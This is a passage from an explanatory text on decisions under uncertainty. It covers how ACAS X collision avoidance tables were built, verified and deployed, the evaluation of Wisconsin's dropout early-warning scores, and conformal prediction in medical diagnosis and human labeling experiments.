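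The best advice also depends on how many pilots respond in time. If only 40% do and an advisory still has a cost of 60, waiting has a cost of 114 and advising has a cost of 96, so the system should advise at once. If it used a table calculated for the more responsive pilots, it would still wait, and the chance of a collision would be 6%.

### What the table guarantees

Dynamic programming finds a way of choosing actions that has the lowest possible expected cost under the designers' model and costs, but the model may not describe real pilots accurately and the costs may not be reasonable.

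The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole system. Altitudes and speeds vary continuously, but the table holds only a grid of values, so ACAS X interpolates between them. Because its sensors are imprecise, it considers several possible positions for each aircraft and averages the table's values over them. This approximation assumes the uncertainty will disappear after the next action. ACAS X also adds some penalties during flight, for example to prevent advice to descend near the ground.

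The method can find good strategies that nobody wrote down as a rule. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some distance apart, it is sometimes best to wait until it is clear which will be higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### Checking the table by proof

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked a development version of the table against a separate model. They called an advisory safe if a pilot who followed it could never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the intruder, the standard threshold for a near mid-air collision.

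Jeannin and colleagues' proofs assume that the pilot begins to comply within a set delay, normally five seconds for a first advisory, and then accelerates up or down at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until reaching the advised vertical speed. They also assume that the intruder keeps its vertical speed constant and that neither aircraft turns. Under these assumptions, the researchers used theorem-proving software to establish the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe. They then compared the results with the table's advice in all 648 billion situations it lists, which took 480 processor cores about eight days. The comparison did not cover the interpolated values, and it treated the aircraft's positions as exactly known.

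Jeannin and colleagues counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but different advice would have met it. They found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion situations in which the pilot had not yet received an advisory. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary. They therefore tried a looser condition, which accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent a near collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained. Not all of these were dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

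Some of the advice was clearly bad. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and an intruder, 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500. They will pass in 20 seconds. If neither changes its vertical speed, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet and the intruder descends 500, so the first aircraft passes 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levels off as the model assumes gains only about 70 feet, and the aircraft pass about 30 feet apart unless a later advisory corrects the mistake. The ACAS X team had already found this fault in simulations and was fixing it.

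In another case, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above the other aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, compared with 2,000 for the aircraft below. The table's advice was to maintain the descent, and no later advisory could have helped. Even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute, would have left the intruder catching up. Advice to climb would have prevented the near collision. Jeannin and colleagues gave the developers a set of test encounters based on cases like this.

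### Tuning the costs

TCAS produces many unwanted alerts. In several years of American monitoring data, about half of all resolution advisories involved aircraft that were flying 500 feet apart vertically on purpose, with the pilots keeping watch on each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had led to TCAS alerts, and on simulations of particular procedures. In three common and normally safe situations, the two systems issued these numbers of advisories:

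| Situation | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the designers had not included them in the model they used to calculate the table, though the table was still optimal for that model. Across all their tests, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported 40% fewer alerts than with TCAS and a 47% lower collision risk.

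The designers set the costs by tuning them, rather than by measuring how much harm an unnecessary alert does. They calculated a table, simulated its advice, asked experts which alerts were unacceptable, and changed the costs or the model. Katz and colleagues say this tuning took 15 months. The final costs are best understood as settings that produced behavior the experts would accept. "Optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, but the approach let pilots and regulators judge the advice without having to agree on a numerical cost for an alert.

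The aviation news site The Air Current has more recently reported 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower collision risk. If these figures are comparable with those from 2012, the designers gave up some of the safety gain to reduce alerts further, but the difference may also come from the choice of test encounters.

The team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. These improved the simulations and exposed several faults, but they were too few to establish how safe the system was, and the pilots had to stay safely apart. In a field test, the system flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The test was mainly meant to find out whether the alerts were acceptable, and it led to changes in the traffic alerts and in how the system tracks other aircraft.

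*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way of searching simulations for ACAS X's most likely failures. It reports that RTCA, an American standards organization, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. Monitoring continues once a system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast the details of each resolution advisory they issue, and researchers can compare these with radar tracks.

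### When pilots do something else

On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they did. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that was complying and telling them to climb. Its rules did not allow this reversal, but engineers later changed them to deal with this situation.

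A model that assumes pilots will comply does not account for other advice they may have to weigh. ACAS X allows for a wide range of response times and recalculates its advice every second from the aircraft's actual movements, so it can react when a pilot does not comply. But a pilot who deliberately descends when advised to climb is different from one who is slow to climb. Rules outside the software partly address this problem. Pilots must now give resolution advisories priority over a controller's instructions, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know it is responding to an advisory.

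Pilots still often fail to follow the advice. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data covering nine million flight hours in Europe and classified only 38% of TCAS advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of pilots were still not flying it correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34%. According to The Air Current, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives higher compliance rates of 65% for advice to climb and 70% for advice to descend. Both rates fall sharply near the ground.

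*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the European study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely. Since most advisories in the American data came during normal operations, many of those pilots were probably right. The averages therefore may not show how pilots behave when a collision is imminent.

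Unnecessary alerts may also make pilots less likely to respond to later ones. The Air Current cites studies in which pilots reacted more readily when there were fewer nuisance alerts. The ACAS X model covers one encounter at a time, so it can only roughly approximate this effect through the penalty it assigns to each advisory.

### Why collisions are too rare for a field test

Jet airliners and other jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year worldwide. A rate of one collision per 650 million hours would mean about one collision every nine years. If all of these aircraft switched to a new system tomorrow, researchers would need about 1.95 billion flight hours without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than before. That would take 26 years, during which traffic, air traffic control and the system itself would all change.

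Researchers can use a model to estimate how often a rare event happens from events that are common enough to measure. Radar shows how aircraft approach each other, and monitoring shows how pilots respond. With these data, researchers can simulate millions of encounters, sampling dangerous ones more often and correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

The same approach gives a rough idea of how much compliance matters. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS divided the collision risk by about 62 when both aircraft had it and followed its advice, and by about 8 when only one aircraft had it. Suppose one crew receives advice to climb and follows it 65% of the time, while the other receives advice to descend and follows it 70% of the time. If their choices are independent, both comply in 45.5% of encounters, only one complies in 44%, and neither complies in 10.5%. If ignoring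 TCAS is equivalent to not having it, the remaining share of the original risk is

0.455/62 + 0.44/8 + 0.105 ≈ 0.17

TCAS then reduces the risk by a factor of about 6 instead of 62. This gap is much larger than the one between TCAS and ACAS X in simulations, so getting pilots to comply may reduce risk more than improving the table. The estimated reduction would be smaller if some pilots flew in the direction opposite to the advice, and larger if pilots complied more often in real emergencies.

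### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

The FAA's technical standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. Yet in early 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA had not certified any commercial version of ACAS X.

Interest in the system grew after January 29, 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, because it does not issue them below 1,000 feet and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. ACAS Xa has the same cutoff, so it would not have issued one either. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. Investigators calculated that ACAS X would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact.

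The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, recommended requiring ACAS X on aircraft that now carry TCAS and on helicopters in the busiest airspace. A House bill would have the FAA study a lower cutoff for ACAS Xa (House Armed Services Committee, *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*). A March 2026 version of the bill would also require the helicopter variant, ACAS Xr, on some civilian rotorcraft, according to a House Transportation Committee summary (2026).

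*Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a compromise bill that congressional leaders announced on December 7, 2026. The bill would require nearly all aircraft in crowded airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. ACAS X needs this equipment, but ADS-B In alone does not tell a pilot whether to climb or descend.

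## Wisconsin's early warnings of school dropout

Failing to graduate from high school is far more common than a mid-air collision, so researchers can count how often it happens with and without a warning. About 6,000 students drop out of Wisconsin's public schools each year, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Most leave in the last two years of high school, but low attendance and other signs often appear in the middle grades. In 2012 the department launched DEWS to warn schools while there was still time to act.

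### What schools received

DEWS used a student's records from one school year, in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14), to produce a score for the next year. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and results on state reading and math tests. The model also used the student's school and personal details such as race, gender and family income. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew.

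The score ran from 0 to 100 and estimated the percentage chance that the student would graduate on time, within four years of starting high school. Its margin of error was about 3 points for nearly every student. A student was rated high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. High risk therefore meant a score below about 75.5, and low risk one above about 81.5. The department had picked 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, and schools could use a different cutoff.

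School staff could log in to a state website to see the scores, but they were not required to. Counselors were the main users, and the labels helped them decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction recommended starting with the high-risk students and combining the score with more recent local information. Its *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, for whom a school could choose a program that research has shown to improve attendance.

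The state did not require schools to do any of this, and it offered training but no money for extra help. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), co-written by Jared Knowles, who had designed DEWS, said that the policy often had "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school".

### How accurate the scores were

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with their later graduation records. The table gives approximate results for 1,000 typical students. Its last column follows from the other two.

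| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 83% | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 97% | 25 |

Of the students who did not graduate on time, about half had a high-risk label and more than a third had a low-risk label. Only 11% of all students had a high-risk label.

Schools saw the labels as colors, with red for high risk. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin objected to the use of race and wrote that the algorithm was often wrong. About 70% of students labeled red graduated on time, though some may have done so because the warning led to help. Red was therefore a poor prediction that a student would drop out but a much better indicator of relative risk, since red students were about ten times as likely as green ones not to graduate on time.

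The scores had an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that Knowles had estimated in *Of Needles and Haystacks*, an early paper on the system. They were also poorly calibrated. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. But about 80% of non-white students with that score graduated on time, and the rate for white students was higher.

Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign, because students with higher scores still graduated more often and schools mainly needed a ranking. But the ranking was unfair between groups. White students with an 80% chance of graduating had scores around 35, while non-white students with the same chance had scores around 60. A counselor who worked up from the lowest score would have reached the white students first. This was a serious fault in a system meant partly to narrow the gap between a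 94% graduation rate for white students and a 75% rate for Black students.

### Comparing students on either side of a cutoff

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction maintained that its predictions could lead to help that kept students in school. Comparing the 70% and 83% graduation rates in the table cannot test this claim, because the students labeled high risk were more likely to struggle even without the label.

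Perdomo and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called regression discontinuity. A student with a score of 75.4 is almost the same as one with 75.6, but the first is labeled high-risk and the second moderate-risk. If the high-risk label leads to effective help, the graduation rate should be higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

Suppose 2,000 students have scores within one point of the cutoff:

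| Score | Label | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| 74.5–75.0 | High risk | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| 75.0–75.5 | High risk | 435 of 500 (87%) |
| 75.5–76.0 | Moderate risk | 415 of 500 (83%) |
| 76.0–76.5 | Moderate risk | 420 of 500 (84%) |

Within each label, the graduation rate rises by one percentage point per row, as it should if the scores are informative, but it drops at the cutoff. To estimate the size of the drop, we extend the trend on each side to a score of exactly 75.5, half a row beyond the middle of the nearest group. This gives a rate of 87.5% with a high-risk label and 82.5% with a moderate-risk one, so the estimated effect of the high-risk label is 5 points. Comparing the averages on each side (86.5% and 83.5%) would give only 3 points, because it would not account for the slightly higher underlying risk of the students below the cutoff.

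Even with 2,000 students, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

The real results were very similar:

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
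| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

If the high-risk label had no effect, a gap of at least 4.8 points in either direction would still occur about one time in six. The method also assumes that only the label changes abruptly at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues checked that students on both sides had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools, and that scores did not bunch on one side, as they might if somebody had adjusted them.

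The size of the estimate depends on how many students the comparison includes. The estimated effect of the high-risk label was 5.7 points using students within half a point of the cutoff, and 2.4 using students within two points. The wider range includes more students but relies more heavily on the trend being a straight line. Both confidence intervals included zero. Perdomo and colleagues note that a 75% interval for the main estimate, 0.8 to 8.8 points, excludes zero, but this is a much weaker standard of evidence.

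This is not good evidence that DEWS failed. A rise of 4.8 points would be about the difference in graduation rate between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so if every high-risk student benefited by that much, about 340 more students per year would graduate on time. The confidence interval ranges from about 140 fewer on-time graduates per year to 830 more.

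### Effects the comparison cannot detect

The comparison covers only about 2% of the students in the study, all of them close to a cutoff. It doesn't show the effect on a student with a score of 30, whom a counselor might have helped much more, or who might have needed more help than the school had. It also misses any benefit shared by students on both sides of the cutoff. If a principal saw a long list of red names and improved attendance across the whole school, graduation might rise just as much above the cutoff as below it.

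The comparison measures the effect of the label, so it can also miss the effect of the score itself. A counselor who reads the scores will treat 75.4 and 75.6 alike. If a school sets its own cutoff at 65, any jump in graduation will occur there rather than at the state's cutoff.

A gap in graduation rates at the cutoff could also exaggerate the benefit of the labels. Suppose a school has one tutoring place and gives it to a student labeled high risk instead of an equally needy student labeled moderate risk. The labels make the first student more likely to graduate and the second less likely. The gap between them grows, although the school may graduate no more students than it would have without the labels.

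Perdomo and colleagues limited the comparison to districts that had logged in at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. This was sensible, because scores cannot help if nobody looks at them. But the login records begin in 2018, after all the students in the study had started high school, so they do not show whether anyone looked at these students' scores when it mattered.

A second test looked for effects away from the cutoffs. If the scores influenced graduation, adding a student's score should improve a graduation forecast that already uses all the inputs behind that score. Adding it raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. However, this test works only if students with the same inputs sometimes get different scores. Retraining the models each year created some variation, but perhaps too little to reveal an effect.

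### What the school already reveals

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student, including their school and district. They trained a second only on information about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil, household income and the education of local adults. Both models were trained on about 160,000 students and tested on the other 40,000.

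| The 11% of students each model ranked most at risk | All information | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The second model was nearly as good at finding students who needed help. This is because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and most students at the same school had similar predicted chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Over 90% of the students at those schools qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, a common measure of low family income.

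Suppose some form of help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. The 11% of the test group at highest risk is about 4,400 students, so helping them would produce 220 more graduates, and using the more accurate model to choose them would not increase that number. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's main problem is finding help that works rather than finding the students. School-level information is also cheaper to collect, and a state can use it, unlike individual scores, to direct money to smaller classes or better buildings.

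The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that help has the same effect on every student. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time to do so. The individual model's group contains about 1,716 such students and the school model's group about 1,408, so the gains would be about 215 and 176 graduates, making individual prediction 22% more effective. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school model could also come out ahead, because its group has better attendance and test scores and may need less help to graduate. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

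School-level targeting also misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test group were not in the school model's high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90%. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend schools where staff have more time for them. They also warn against applying their results to places with a very different population, such as New York City.

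Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), two of whom had worked on the Wisconsin study, later compared the two approaches more generally. They found that individual prediction did better only when inequality between schools (or similar units) was low and the budget for help was large. A small budget can go entirely to the worst-off schools, where many students need help. A larger budget also reaches schools where most students would graduate anyway, so knowing which ones would not becomes more useful.

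### Whether schools could have used the scores better

Schools may have known which students to help but had too few tutors or counselors to do so. Clune and Knowles raised a similar concern in 2016, citing an unpublished study of middle-school principals that found only a weak link between DEWS and the help students received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether high-risk students received no extra help, which more staff might fix, or received help that did not work.

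The scores also gave schools limited guidance on what to do. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's performance does not improve it unless someone intervenes, for example with tutoring or financial support. Two students with a score of 60 may need different help if one misses school to look after a younger brother and the other cannot follow the math lessons. DEWS helped distinguish such cases by rating attendance, behavior, changes of school and test results separately. A student who had missed more than 20 days, for instance, was rated high-risk for attendance, but the rating did not explain why the student was absent.

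Clune and Knowles wanted schools to follow a fuller process, in which a team reviews the warnings, matches each student to a form of help, and tracks whether it is working. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomized trial, begun in 2014, that tested this kind of process in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in the schools assigned to use it, but it had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. These trials weaken the case that better organization would have been enough. However, schools in the first trial had considerable trouble carrying out the process, and both trials were too short to follow most students to graduation.

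The state withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, six months after Perdomo and colleagues released the first version of their study. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. It did not mention the study, and it told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. In August 2026, the department still described the system's future as under evaluation on its website.

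## Conformal prediction and retinal screening: guarantees and refusals in use

Wisconsin's dropout scores came with a margin of error, but the accuracy of that margin depended on the model. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. It guarantees the coverage, or how often such sets contain the true answer, however bad the model is.

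Software can also handle uncertainty by abstaining, or giving no answer when a case is too uncertain. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease did this in Thai clinics by rejecting images that fell below a fixed quality threshold. The threshold did not come from conformal prediction and carried no guarantee.

### From 99 past patients to a set of answers

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible cause of a patient's abdominal pain. The hospital also has records of 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom the developers used to build the model. These are the calibration cases. To produce sets with 90% coverage, the software does the following:

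1. For each of the 99 patients, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. The result is the patient's score, and a high score means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, it calculates a score for every possible diagnosis in the same way, and puts each diagnosis with a score no higher than the cutoff into the set.

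If the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives a new patient a 70% probability of appendicitis, 25% of non-specific pain and 5% of a perforated ulcer, the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains appendicitis and non-specific pain. If the model gave appendicitis 97%, the set would contain only appendicitis.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, give the general rule. With n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the position of the cutoff in the sorted list is

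(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

which is 100 × 0.9 = 90 in the example.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the 99 past patients and the new one are equally likely. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score is above the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means it has one of the 10 ranks from 91 to 100. Coverage is therefore 90%, or possibly higher if scores tie. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model produces larger and therefore less useful sets.

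The 90% coverage is an average over the sets of calibration patients a hospital might have. With 99 calibration patients, the long-run coverage at one hospital will fall between about 83% and 95% in 19 cases out of 20. With 999, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

### What 90% can hide

The guarantee applies to the average across all patients. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The software then meets a 90% target even though its prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis for 55% of patients in the smaller group.

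A developer who knows the groups in advance can calculate a separate cutoff for each one. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues describe this variant, called Mondrian conformal prediction, in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). It guarantees the chosen coverage within each group, but it needs enough calibration cases in every group. A group that makes up a tenth of 99 calibration patients has about ten cases, and with ten, the cutoff for 90% coverage is the highest score among them. With eight or fewer, no cutoff guarantees 90%, and the set has to contain every diagnosis.

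A more basic problem is that prediction sets can meet their coverage target and still miss every infection, as they do in the example ward. The alarm there sounds for 114 of 1,000 patients. Of those 114, 14% have the infection, compared with about 0.5% of the other 886. If the calibration cases have the same proportions and the target is 90%, the cutoff is 0.14, and every patient gets the set "no infection". Coverage is 98%, above the target, but the set is wrong for all 20 patients who have the infection. A doctor who saw the probabilities would treat the 114 patients with an alarm, because their risk is above the treatment threshold.

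Separate cutoffs do not help here. The alarm misses a fifth of the infected patients, so the software can cover 90% of them only by putting "infection" in every set. Every patient would then get a set containing both answers. The guarantee would hold for both infected and uninfected patients, but the doctor would learn nothing from the sets.

### Prostate biopsies, at home and elsewhere

Olsson and colleagues applied conformal prediction to software that detects cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies. They evaluated it offline on stored images, mostly from a Swedish screening trial, with a coverage target of 99.9%. When the prediction set contained both "cancer" and "benign", the software flagged the biopsy for a pathologist.

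| Biopsies | Errors by the model alone | Errors with conformal prediction | Flagged for a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the laboratory and scanners used in training | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare types of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

A prediction set that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so the fall from 14 errors to 1 came entirely from handing cases to pathologists. If the one remaining error was among the original 14, the 175 flagged biopsies included 13 mistakes and 162 correct answers, a ratio of about 1 to 12. Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of 2% for pathologists in general. At that rate, pathologists would misread three or four of the flagged biopsies, bringing the total to four or five errors with the one that remained. That would still be a large improvement on 14, but the flagged biopsies may well be much harder than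 average, in which case pathologists would make more errors.

A low coverage target can also make the prediction sets miss more often than the model's single best guess. The researchers had the software grade each cancer on a five-step scale of aggressiveness and set the target at 67%, because agreement by two-thirds of a panel of experts counts as a consensus. For the lowest grade, the sets missed the pathologist's answer in 28% of cases, while the single best guess missed it in 15%. The sets still met the target, which allows an error rate of up to 33%. When the researchers raised the target for this grade to 85%, the sets missed 12%.

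The guarantee failed on images from a different scanner or laboratory. Olsson and colleagues took biopsies that had been scanned on two machines, trained the software on images from one, and tested it on images from the other. The error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every target they tried, and it was also too high on slides from two other laboratories. Errors on the rare tissue exceeded the limit too, with 3 in 179, or about 17 times the tolerated 0.1%, although the flags still prevented most of the mistakes there.

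Conformal prediction makes such failures easier to detect, because users can compare the observed error rate with the stated one. A statistical test detected the new scanner after 49 biopsies, and the other two laboratories after 10 and 12. A hospital could run this check before relying on the software, though someone would have to collect the cases. Olsson and colleagues did not test their system prospectively. The COMPOSER sepsis system, which also uses conformal prediction to decide when to abstain, has been deployed in American hospitals.

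### Whether sets help people choose

A doctor usually has to settle on one diagnosis, so a set is useful only if the doctor chooses well from it. Cresswell and colleagues tested this with 600 paid online participants. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Participants got no help, a model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

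People were more accurate on all three tasks with conformal sets than with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Sets with only one answer helped the most. With a less refined method that produced larger sets from the same model, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

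But the model's top answer was correct on 67.2% of the emotion task, and on two of the three tasks, people with either kind of list did worse than the model alone. Participants could not just adopt the model's top answer, because neither list showed which one it was. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty is better than one of fixed length, but it does not show that a list is better than a single answer with a probability.

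In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the 16 had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the model's training data. To compare forms of advice, the researchers showed participants either no advice, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities.

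On the easier corrupted photographs, people were right 90% of the time with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and only 80% with conformal sets, although all three always included the correct label. The harder ones produced a different order:

| Photographs | No advice | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and corrupted, smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
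| Hard and corrupted, larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All 16 photographs | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

The model's top answer was almost always wrong on the hard corrupted photographs, so people who saw it did worse than people with no advice. The conformal sets included the right label 90% of the time, but it was hard to find among 30 or 91 labels. With the larger sets, people did no better than they would have alone. The overall figures depend on the choice of photographs, three-quarters of which were corrupted. With more ordinary photographs, people shown the top answer might well have done best.

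The 90% coverage on corrupted photographs was also partly luck. Exchangeability did not hold for these photographs, and Zhang and colleagues found coverage nearer 80% in other samples. They note that prediction sets might stop helping if coverage fell much further.

Both experiments were offline. The participants were members of the public who labeled stored material, and only a bonus depended on their answers. A pathologist who knows the patient's history has information that the model lacks, and might choose better from a prediction set or have less need of one.

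According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the best use of a calibrated probability follows from decision theory, but the best use of a prediction set is also not fully defined. In the abdominal pain example, a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know which diagnosis is more likely, but the set "appendicitis or non-specific pain" is the same whether the probabilities are 70% and 25% or the other way around.

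One solution is to let people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez that suggests this makes choices more accurate when the model is well calibrated. But people then can't choose the correct answer when the set omits it, so a set with 90% coverage limits even the best doctor to 90% accuracy.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, instead start with the expert's own list of plausible answers. The software removes improbable answers from the list and adds ones that the expert may have overlooked. It uses one cutoff for answers on the list and another for the rest. If H is the expert's list, C the final set and Y the true answer, the method guarantees that

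P(Y is not in C | Y is in H) ≤ ε
P(Y is in C | Y is not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

The first line limits how often the software discards a correct answer that the expert listed. The second sets a minimum for how often it recovers a correct answer that the expert missed. The designers choose ε and δ.

These guarantees again require exchangeability, and Noorani and colleagues point out that using the software can destroy it. A doctor who learns that the software is good at spotting appendicitis may stop listing it, so the lists no longer resemble the ones in the calibration data. Their second version adjusts the cutoffs after every case and needs no assumption about the order of cases, but it needs the true answer to each case before the next. A hospital may not have that answer for days, and may never have it for patients who go home and recover.

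### Judging uncertainty by the decisions it leads to

Most research on uncertainty in machine learning does not involve users. Researchers compare methods by generic measures, such as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method that scores better on such measures can be less useful for decisions.

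In the example ward, score B gave risks of 2%, 16% and 90% to three groups in which 1%, 8% and 60% of patients had the infection, so its expected calibration error is 3.5 percentage points. A score that gives everybody the average risk of 5% has an error of zero and therefore ranks above score B on this measure. But at the 10% threshold, following score B gains 220 units, while following the constant score means treating nobody and gains nothing.

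Schneider and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat. They ask whether a measure ranks models by their average usefulness across some weighting of the possible treatment thresholds. For expected calibration error, they prove that no weighting works. Other common measures do correspond to a weighting, but often an odd one:

- Accuracy gives all the weight to a threshold of 50%, as if a needless treatment were exactly as bad as a missed infection. Scores A and B are both 96% accurate on the ward, although score A gains 30 units more.
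- The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), weights all thresholds equally.
- Negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, gives the most weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. At those extremes, treating everyone or treating nobody is nearly always right, so a model has little to add.

They propose instead stating which thresholds are plausible and averaging the usefulness of the model's advice over those. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, evaluators could use the 5% to 40% range that clinicians had given. In their experiments, measures of this kind, unlike the conventional measures, consistently agreed with how useful the models turned out to be for decisions.

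This is a clear improvement for comparing models, but it assumes that the user takes the best action given the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' participants often failed to choose the right label when it was shown to them. The best measure also depends on the purpose. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, observe that an uncertainty signal adequate for one role can be inadequate for another. For instance, the size of a conformal set might be good enough to decide which biopsies a pathologist should look at first but no help in choosing a treatment.

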